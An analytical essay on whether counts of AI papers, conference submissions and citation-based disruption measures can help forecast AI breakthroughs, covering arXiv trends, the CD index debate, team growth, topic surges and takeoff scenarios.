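*Authors and titles for July 2026* lists 4,580 cs.AI entries, 7% fewer than in October 2025. However, July is usually a quieter month, and in 2025 it had about 80% as many computer science entries as October. If cs.AI followed the same pattern, it had roughly 3,950 entries in July 2025, and the 2026 figure is about 16% higher. That would be a much slower rise than in the previous three years, but comparing a single month with an estimate gives only weak evidence.

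### Steady growth in machine learning

In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv* (2026), the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham tested whether AI had caused a surge in new papers by comparing growth from 2022 to 2024 with growth from 2024 to 2026. The number of machine learning papers grew 18% a year in both periods, though he would have expected that field to show the biggest jump. Growth rose elsewhere on arXiv, from 14% to 19% a year in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics.

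He also warned that researchers can easily create a false surge by sorting arXiv papers by the date of the latest version instead of the original date, both of which the site keeps. Authors can revise a paper whenever they like, so this moves old papers into recent years.

Suppose a site opens in 2023 and gets 1,000 new papers every year. Each year, authors revise a fifth of the papers from earlier years. The two ways of counting give these results at the end of 2025.

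| Year | By date first posted | By date last updated |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 640 |
| 2024 | 1,000 | 960 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The second method makes flat publication look like growth of nearly 50% a year. The error is hard to notice because the total of 3,000 papers is correct. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026) chart avoids this error by counting only new submissions.

Goldsmith-Pinkham's result is good evidence against a recent explosion in machine learning papers. But it doesn't cover all of AI, and computer science as a whole grew faster than machine learning, so some of the growth in AI research may have been in other categories.

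### Databases of published papers

Counts based on arXiv miss work that appears only in journals or at conferences. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses OpenAlex, a much broader database. The report counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024.

An automated classifier identifies which of these publications are about AI. It compares titles and abstracts with a list of 15,000 computer science topics, so it can find AI papers whatever category their authors chose. The count leaves out papers in languages other than English and anything that OpenAlex doesn't index. One paper can have several topics, so the counts for individual topics add up to more than twice the total number of papers.

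The number of AI publications rose by 6.3% in 2024, below the average of about 9% a year since 2013. By this measure, growth has slowed, but databases often add papers late, which can understate growth in the latest year.

Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) uses figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET also identifies AI papers automatically, but it includes papers in Chinese as well as English, and papers that apply AI as well as those that develop it. Its count covers journal articles, conference papers, preprints, books and theses. A paper with authors in the United States and Japan counts once for each country, so adding up the country counts would overstate the world total.

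The CSET series covers only 2015 to 2023, so it can't show whether the models of 2025 and 2026 changed how much researchers publish. In April 2026, Our World in Data did not expect an update until October.

Forecasts of breakthroughs depend heavily on which publication count is used. Suppose we apply Alexander's rule to the amount of research done instead of the years elapsed, papers are a fair measure of research, and new paradigms are not getting harder to find. If AI research grows by 9% a year, as in Stanford's long-run figures, the chance of a successor to the transformer within three years of 2026 is about 35%. The chance rises to about 45% at the 18% growth rate of machine learning papers and 66% at the 42% rate of cs.AI.

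### Conference submissions

Much of the field's best-known work appears at a few large conferences. NeurIPS is one of the largest, and its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, which is also growth of 18% a year.

Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) grew far more suddenly. They rose from 1,037 in 2015 to 12,107 in 2025, an average of 28% a year, according to the encyclopedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. ICML (2026) reported 24,661 main-track submissions for 2026, twice as many as the year before.

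Here, an AI paper means any paper submitted to an AI conference. The count includes papers that are rejected and never published, but excludes those submitted only to journals or other conferences.

ICML submissions can double while the field grows much more slowly. Even if all 12,554 extra submissions were new papers, they would equal only about 9% of the computer science papers posted on arXiv in 2025.

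Many of these submissions were probably not new, because researchers often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by the user root, reported 19,797 submissions to ICLR, another large AI conference. A paper that NeurIPS rejected in September 2025 could have gone to ICLR that autumn and then to ICML in January, and it would count three times in a total for the three conferences.

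Submissions could surge without any increase in new research if authors resubmitted rejected papers more often. Suppose authors write 10,000 new papers before each conference, and every conference rejects three-quarters of what it receives. If authors resubmit 40% of the rejected papers, each conference eventually gets about 14,300 submissions. If they resubmit 80%, it gets 25,000. AI tools could raise the resubmission rate by making it quicker to revise a paper, though nobody has shown how much of ICML's increase came from this.

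In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML's programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, worried that "thinly sliced contributions" were also adding to submissions. These are cases where authors submit many papers with small variations on one theme. They thought generative AI was making the problem worse. Counting accepted papers instead of submissions doesn't avoid the problem. ICML accepted 6,552 papers in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, but its acceptance rate stayed at about 27%, so acceptances rose almost exactly in line with submissions.

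### AI's share of research

The share of arXiv's computer science entries that also appeared under its AI category, cs.AI, rose from about 20% in October 2022 to 32% three years later. Relabelling could explain part of this rise too. AI made up 40.9% of all computer science publications in 2024 under Stanford's broader definition.

Text searches show AI spreading into papers on other subjects. The British innovation foundation Nesta estimated that almost 20% of arXiv papers in computing and machine learning in 2017 had substantial deep learning content. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that more than 40% of the recent computer science papers it sampled mentioned LLMs or used a similar phrase. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a paper can mention an LLM without being about one.

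The blog Shape of Code tracked the share of papers in arXiv's software engineering category that were related to LLMs. If that share kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 100% in about 18 months, though the blog expected growth to slow before then. A count limited to arXiv's AI categories would miss many of these papers.

Computer science is also becoming a larger part of arXiv. The number of computer science papers grew by 25% a year between 2022 and 2025. Across all subjects, Open Data Pages counted about 244,000 papers in 2024, roughly 16% more than in 2023. Science (2026) reported in March that arXiv expected more than 300,000 in 2026, which would require growth of only about 11% a year from 2024.

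Outside computer science, AI's share of research is much smaller but has also grown. Stanford HAI counted about 80,150 AI publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% from 2024. AI accounted for between 5.8% and 8.8% of research, depending on the field, compared with less than 1% in 2010. Many of these papers use AI to study something else. For example, a biologist who uses AI to predict a protein's shape raises AI's share of biology research without looking for a new AI paradigm.

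### Earlier slowdowns

AI publication has looked flat before. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* show that NeurIPS, then called NIPS, grew from 90 papers in 1987 to 143 in 1990, then published between 127 and 158 a year through 1995, with no clear upward trend. But these counts cover only accepted papers, and conference organisers decide how many they have room for. Submissions could have risen or fallen a great deal without changing the counts, so they don't establish that AI research had stopped growing.

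The slowdown between 2020 and 2022 is better documented, because it appears in arXiv's own counts. Growth in new computer science papers fell from 25% a year to 9%, though there were still about 10,800 more of them in 2022 than in 2020. The number of papers from other fields that were also listed under computer science dipped slightly, from 12,154 to 11,907.

### AI-written papers and stricter rules

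AI can raise publication counts by helping researchers do more work, but also by producing papers that contain little or no research. CERN Courier reported in July 2026 that arXiv would suspend authors for a year if their papers contained clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real results of an experiment.

Rejection rates at arXiv have climbed, and the number of papers it holds for further checks has climbed faster. The public counts therefore depend on how strict its moderators are, and submissions could be growing much faster than posted papers. Suppose arXiv gets 100 submissions one year and rejects 5, then gets 140 the next year and rejects 28. Submissions rise by 40%, but posted papers rise only from 95 to 112, or about 18%.

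Nobody has a reliable count of the AI-written papers that get through. In a comment on *Looks Like it is Happening…*, a blog post about AI-written physics papers, a reader who kept a folder of obvious examples from a small area of particle physics said they had gone from one a month to one a week during 2025. This suggests a rapid rise, but about 50 papers a year in one area is too few to affect the totals, and the reader may have missed good ones.

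Conferences have also tightened their rules. In June, NeurIPS (2026) explained that papers in its position paper track, which publishes arguments rather than new results, had to be substantially written by people. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and other minor changes.

arXiv had already restricted papers of this kind. On 31 October 2025, as Singh (2025) describes, it began to require proof of peer review before it would post reviews and position papers in computer science. Ordinary research papers were unaffected, according to The Decoder, which added that arXiv might extend the policy to other subjects.

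The number of new computer science papers fell by 17% the next month, from 13,732 in October to 11,386 in November. Most of the fall looks seasonal, because the number also fell by 16% between October and November 2020, and by 11% between the same months in 2022. The new rule probably removed some papers.

arXiv added two more rules in early 2026. On 21 January it tightened its endorsement policy, so a university email address is no longer enough for a new author to post (arXiv, *latest news*). Since 11 February, authors have also had to provide an English version of every paper (Physics Today, 2026). Both rules could reduce the count even if people do just as much research.

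Early figures suggest that computer science kept growing anyway. By 28 January, *Authors and titles for January 2026* had 10,471 entries, including papers from other subjects. That was already 9% more than in all of January 2025. If the last three days of the month were typical, the increase for the whole month was about 20%.

### More names on each paper

If AI made researchers much more productive, each researcher might publish more papers. In June 2026, Brand looked for this in the past 20 years of arXiv records. He found that publication in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence category, had more than quadrupled in recent years and was growing faster than in any other large category. In other categories, he saw at most a slight, recent acceleration.

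Among authors who had posted on arXiv before 2020, the number of papers with each author's name on them had risen sharply. But when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the number per author was lower and fairly flat, so most of the apparent gain came from larger teams.

If two researchers who each write two papers a year alone start adding each other's names to everything, each will have four papers a year, but together they will still produce only four. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors corrects for this, but it can also hide a real gain if larger teams tackle harder problems and produce better papers.

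Papers did not seem to contain more results, as Brand found no clear increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. He also represented the meaning of about 380,000 abstracts as lists of numbers and measured how close each was to the most similar abstracts from the previous month. Abstracts had become more alike over time, including in cs.AI, and language research showed the clearest change after ChatGPT appeared. Brand thought this was mainly because more people were studying LLMs, not because LLMs were writing the papers.

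### Research that companies keep private

Counts of papers also miss research that companies don't publish. Stanford HAI's lists of the 100 most-cited AI papers each year give the best evidence that companies are publishing less of their important work. Companies working without academic partners wrote 17 of the top 100 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only 6 in 2024. Over the same period, industry's share of notable new models kept growing.

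These lists leave some room for doubt. Part of the fall could reflect more collaboration, because papers by companies and universities together are counted separately. Papers from 2024 have also had less time to collect citations. And some companies still publish influential work. Google, for example, tied with Stanford University for the most papers in the 2024 list, with seven each.

Company secrecy has little effect on the total number of papers. In 2024, industry produced about 11.5% of AI publications whose authors' institutions were known. If every company had stopped publishing, two years of growth at the 2024 rate would have replaced the missing papers.

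Secrecy affects what papers contain much more than how many are published. Nobody would have foreseen the shift to reasoning models by counting papers while OpenAI was developing its first one in private.

Brand considered whether private laboratories had received most of the benefits of AI-assisted research, but he was sceptical. Five months later, METR published evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic, which made this explanation more plausible. The number of machine learning papers could keep growing by 18% a year while a few companies improve their models much faster, because those companies can use what they learn without publishing it.

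## Whether more papers mean more breakthroughs

A count of AI papers helps to forecast breakthroughs only if more researchers write more papers, more papers contain more new ideas, and more new ideas include more breakthroughs, meaning advances that change the field's methods. Those breakthroughs then have to make AI more capable. Small losses at each step compound. If each doubling of a step's input raised its output by only 50%, doubling the number of researchers would bring 50% more papers, 27% more new ideas, 15% more breakthroughs and 8% more progress in capability.

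### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of researchers with their results instead of counting papers. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of people working on it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also finds declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites its estimate that research productivity across the American economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year.

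Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as one idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. The historical data fit both assumptions. Bloom and colleagues also switched measures, using percentage growth for chips and crops but added years of life for medicine.

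The critics are right about the word "idea", and Bloom and colleagues had conceded that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But percentage growth is the more useful measure for takeoff, because it determines how long each doubling takes. By that measure, ideas can get much harder to find and still come fast enough to sustain rapid growth. The number of chip researchers doubled roughly every ten years while transistor counts doubled every two, so each doubling of research produced about five doublings of transistor counts. That is an *r* of about 5, far above the level at which a software explosion becomes possible in the simplest model.

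Guzey and colleagues also point out that progress within one technology is weak evidence about what might replace it. A study of vacuum tubes would have missed the transistor. Similarly, LLMs could run into diminishing returns while AI as a whole did not, if new paradigms kept arriving.

### Large fields hold on to their classics

Extra papers might even hinder new ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that readers who can't keep up judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones. They also argue that many new ideas arrive at once and compete for attention, so the field as a whole adopts none of them. They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, divided into 241 subjects. AI was one of the ten largest subjects.

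For each field, one study compared the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same. The correlation was about 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that published 100,000.

Large fields are usually older, however, and researchers in an older field may have worked out which papers matter. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of size and age. Ten times as many papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, a hundredfold increase accounts for 0.18 of the 0.49 difference, or a little over a third. So size seems to matter, but less than the raw comparison implies.

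A glut of papers may also hurt AI less than most fields. A programmer can often try a new machine learning method on a public test within days, so people can recognize a good method without waiting for overloaded reviewers. The transformer displaced older networks within a few years, while the number of AI papers was growing quickly. A field can also advance while its most-cited papers stay the same. Chu and Evans note that one paper from 1976 had been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet hardly anyone would call molecular biology stagnant.

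Their data also show a problem with the citation test that Hanson proposed to Yudkowsky. When electrical engineering grew from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. Machine learning is a very large field, so its citations might be concentrated even if its discoveries are not lumpy.

### Disruptive papers and their critics

Citations can also indicate whether a paper replaced earlier work or added to it. If later authors cite a paper but none of the work it drew on, it has probably made that work less necessary. The usual measure is the CD index:

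CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Here *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. If *F*, *B* and *R* are 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4. The index runs from −1, for a paper that only builds on earlier work, to 1, for one that completely replaces that work.

Chu and Evans used this measure to estimate how the share of highly disruptive papers changes with the size of a field. The last column is that share multiplied by the number of papers.

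| Papers a year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A hundred times as many papers come with about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. So more papers mean more new directions on this measure, but far fewer than a forecaster would expect from the number of papers alone. The threshold for "highly disruptive" is also low, at a score of about 0.026.

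*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, analysed 45 million papers and 3.5 million patents and found that both had become steadily less disruptive on average, in every field. The version that *Nature* published in 2023 added that the number of highly disruptive works had stayed about the same. By that account, decades of growth in publication added many papers that extend existing work but hardly any more that overturn it.

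The finding set off a long argument about data. A paper with no references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because *B* and *R* are both zero. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a plotting error had left 972,161 papers with a score of 1 out of the published charts, though the averages still included them. Without these papers, the decline almost disappeared. Holst and colleagues then checked 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references, and found that 93 had some. They concluded that the trend mostly reflects better record-keeping.

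Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that their critics' data included millions of editorials and book reviews, as well as 26 Dr. Seuss books, none of which would normally cite anything. They answered the main criticism well by showing that average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010 when they left out every work without references.

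A stronger objection comes from Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), who point out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that reference lists have grown much longer, which pushes the index towards zero. In the example above, if 200 more papers cited one of the original paper's references without citing the paper itself, its score would fall from 0.4 to 0.13. Park and colleagues still found a decline when they left *R* out of the index, but this removes only part of the bias. An author with a longer reference list is also more likely to cite both a paper and its sources, which moves citing papers from *F* to *B*.

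Other kinds of evidence support Park's finding. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some of them use the wording of patents or the features of products instead of citations. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the list, so it isn't a neutral review, but it does include exceptions.

Tang and colleagues reportedly studied 646,100 AI papers and found that disruptiveness fell until 2014, then rose until their data ended in 2019, as deep learning took over. Cao and Cai found that AI patents became less disruptive over roughly the same two decades. The rise in the disruptiveness of papers seems to count against the theory that large fields get stuck, because AI was growing quickly at the time. But deep learning had its breakthrough before the rise, so the new paradigm most likely produced the disruptive papers. If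 so, the rise is not evidence that publishing more papers leads to new paradigms.

Some evidence links new ideas to working technology. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Relationship between the Disruptiveness of Scientific Papers*, examined about 680,000 AI papers and found that inventors were more likely to cite the disruptive ones in patents, and did so sooner. However, a patent citation is only weak evidence that a paper led to a more capable model.

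### From attempts to records

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, use records rather than citations to measure progress. They counted attempts at each task and how many set a new record, in nine domains ranging from superconductors to Formula 1. The AI data cover 10,439 algorithms on 385 tasks. In every domain, the number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts. Records came in bursts with long stalls in between, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took.

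They explain this with a model in which each attempt either refines the current best solution or starts completely fresh. After *n* attempts, the number of records from refinements is roughly proportional to *n*/ln *n*, and the number from fresh starts to ln *n*. Increasing the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 therefore produces about 7.5 times as many records from refinements, but only a third more from fresh starts.

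If fresh starts resemble breakthroughs and papers resemble attempts, the total number of papers must keep doubling to produce breakthroughs at a steady rate, because ln *n* rises by the same amount with each doubling. This is close to Alexander's guess that growth in research and the rising difficulty of ideas cancel out.

The model fits the pattern of records well, but it assumes what matters most here, that every fresh start has the same range of possible quality, however much researchers have learned in the meantime. In practice, fresh starts in AI have benefited from earlier work and better chips. The AI tasks also average only 27 attempts each, too few to test what happens after thousands.

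### The burden of knowledge

One reason new ideas might get harder to find is that researchers have more to learn before they can add anything. If so, they would specialise more, work in larger teams and cite more earlier work. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a forum post, looked for these signs in AI. A search of Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, gave about 328,000 results from 1980 to 2023. Of these, the post kept 5,186 papers in 12 long-running journals and conferences, whose standards had presumably not changed much, and 1,422 arXiv papers with more than 15 citations.

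The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose over the period, and they rose faster on arXiv. The author took this as good evidence of a growing burden of knowledge, but the sample is a strange one for that purpose. It includes a robotics journal and a general computing magazine but leaves out NeurIPS, because the search had found only 48 NeurIPS papers.

A reader thought academic customs explained the trends better. Universities now expect students to publish more, which is easiest if they join each other's papers, and reviewers may expect longer reference lists. The author admitted the original wording was too strong, but answered that the teams behind patents have grown too, and academic customs matter much less there. That is a reasonable defence of the general idea, but it adds nothing specific to AI.

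The same reader suspected that the number of AI papers was growing faster than the number of researchers, which would suggest that ideas were getting easier to find. That inference holds only if the amount of new thinking in a paper stays the same over time. Brand's arXiv data, with credit divided among co-authors, also showed little growth in output per person.

More complete data confirm that teams have grown but can't show why. Poleg, in *Authors per AI Research Paper*, uses OpenAlex to chart the number of authors per AI article from 1990 to 2025, and warns that this number doesn't measure how difficult discoveries are. The chart gives both the average and the median, which is sensible because a few enormous teams can distort the average. If nine papers have four authors each and a tenth has 200, the average is nearly 24 but the median is still four.

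Larger teams could themselves affect how often breakthroughs come. *Below the Surface* repeats a 2019 finding that small teams tend to disrupt a field while large teams develop existing ideas. The OECD's *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science* likewise reports that small teams cover a wider range of concepts. But refining an existing system may take more people than proposing a new one. If so, splitting up large teams would not produce more new ideas. Larger teams can also produce breakthroughs, such as the transformer paper, which had eight authors.

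The OECD essay measures the range of concepts by counting how many of 10,000 phrases from paper titles are different. Between 1900 and 2020, the number of scientific papers grew exponentially, but the range of concepts grew only linearly, and it has grown more slowly since 2004. The range in computer science was still expanding, though less than in physics or biology. This is good evidence that the number of papers grows faster than the number of topics, but weaker evidence about progress, because titles also become repetitive when thousands of researchers take up a method that works, as they have with LLMs.

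### Predicting which topics will surge

The subjects of papers may be more informative than their number. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked topics in 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Some topics stayed small for years and then surged. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

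They then tested whether a surge gives advance warning. A topic got a flag in 2022 if it met four conditions:

- it had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years
- it had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years
- it had appeared at three or more of the five conferences
- it had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

A topic counted as surging if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022.

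| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 223 topics, 30 surged, a base rate of 13.5%, so 71 topics picked at random would have included nine or ten surges. Of the 71 flagged topics, 19 surged. This precision of 27% is twice the base rate, but nearly three-quarters of the flags were false alarms. Recall, the share of all surges that were flagged, was 63%. Federated learning, which trains a model on data spread across many devices, was flagged but then grew only 2.5-fold. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, grew 4.4-fold but wasn't flagged because the term was too old to qualify.

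Even these modest results may overstate how well the method works. Khanbayov and Kurban fixed the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after studying five famous surges, including the LLM surge, which happened during the test period. Their definition of a surge is also loose. The total number of accepted papers grew about 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so the number of papers on a topic could triple while the topic's share of the field rose by only about a third.

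A surge in papers on a topic also differs from a breakthrough, and often follows one. The number of papers on language models rose sharply only after ChatGPT came out. "Reasoning" went from 47 papers in 2024 to 216 in 2025. The topic now has a flag, but it came a year after OpenAI announced o1, too late to be an early sign of reasoning models.

A breakthrough can also leave paper counts almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning made reasoning models possible, yet it is Khanbayov and Kurban's main example of a topic that grew smoothly. It appeared in about 5.6% of the papers in 2017 and 6.1% in 2025. The method was old, and the important change was in how companies used it.

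The flags could still help someone looking for a successor to the transformer. State space models, one of the candidates, went from 11 papers in 2024 to 42 in 2025 and are now flagged, along with 125 other topics. If the flags are as precise as they were before, about 34 of the 126 topics will surge, and most of those surges will be unrelated to a new paradigm.

### If publication rises, levels off or falls

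Applying Alexander's rule to papers instead of years shows how much a change in the number of papers published would affect the chance of a successor to the transformer. This test favors the idea that more papers mean more breakthroughs, because it treats every paper as an equal step towards a new paradigm.

| AI papers a year after 2026 | Successor within 3 years | Successor within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
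| Keep growing by 18% a year | 45% | 85% |
| Stay at the 2026 level | 39% | 68% |
| Fall by 18% a year | 33% | 48% |

Even a collapse in publication lowers the three-year chance by only 12 percentage points, because so much research would still take place in those three years. The difference would be smaller still because papers and breakthroughs are only weakly linked. Publication trends therefore matter little to anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years, and somewhat more to anyone who expects it much later.

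The view that short timelines favour a gradual takeoff assumes that progress comes mainly from refining today's methods. A continued rise in the number of papers would fit that view, because extra papers seem to contribute most through refinements. A plateau would be only weak evidence against it, because a few companies do much of the refining and keep a lot of it private. A fall would count against it if researchers were leaving because LLMs had stopped improving, but not if those companies had hired them.

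People who think that one breakthrough is missing need to know how many researchers are working on something other than LLMs. The total number of papers is almost irrelevant to them. A rise made up entirely of LLM papers would not bring the missing idea closer, and might delay it by drawing people away from alternatives. If the total stayed flat, researchers could still be moving toward or away from LLMs. A fall could even bring the idea closer if researchers disappointed with LLMs moved to other approaches. None of these trends would show how sudden the takeoff would be after the discovery.

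If automated research sets the speed of takeoff, the number of papers could rise because AI does more real research or because it writes more filler. It could also level off or fall during an intelligence explosion if the most productive automated researchers worked inside companies that published nothing. The link between the number of human researchers and the number of new ideas would also matter less. As the forum post suggests, a growing burden of knowledge slows people down, but it would hardly slow an AI that can read everything relevant. Evidence that ideas are getting harder for humans to find may therefore understate what automated researchers could do.

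### Better things to count

The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance measures progress within today's paradigm much better than the number of papers does. Researchers can measure it every year with the same tests, and filler papers don't affect it.

To spot a new paradigm early, researchers could test promising designs at several sizes and publish how their advantage over existing designs changes. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and a new design with the same pattern would deserve attention even if only a few dozen papers mentioned it. It would also help if companies disclosed how much computing power they give to approaches other than LLMs, which they could do without revealing the methods.

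For automated research, the most useful figure is how much faster a team makes progress with AI than without it. Companies could measure this by giving similar projects to teams with and without the newest models. They could also record whether a person or an AI proposed each change in a finished model, and how much the change helped. If AI began to propose the largest improvements as well as the more common small ones, it would be finding breakthroughs, whether or not anybody wrote a paper about them.
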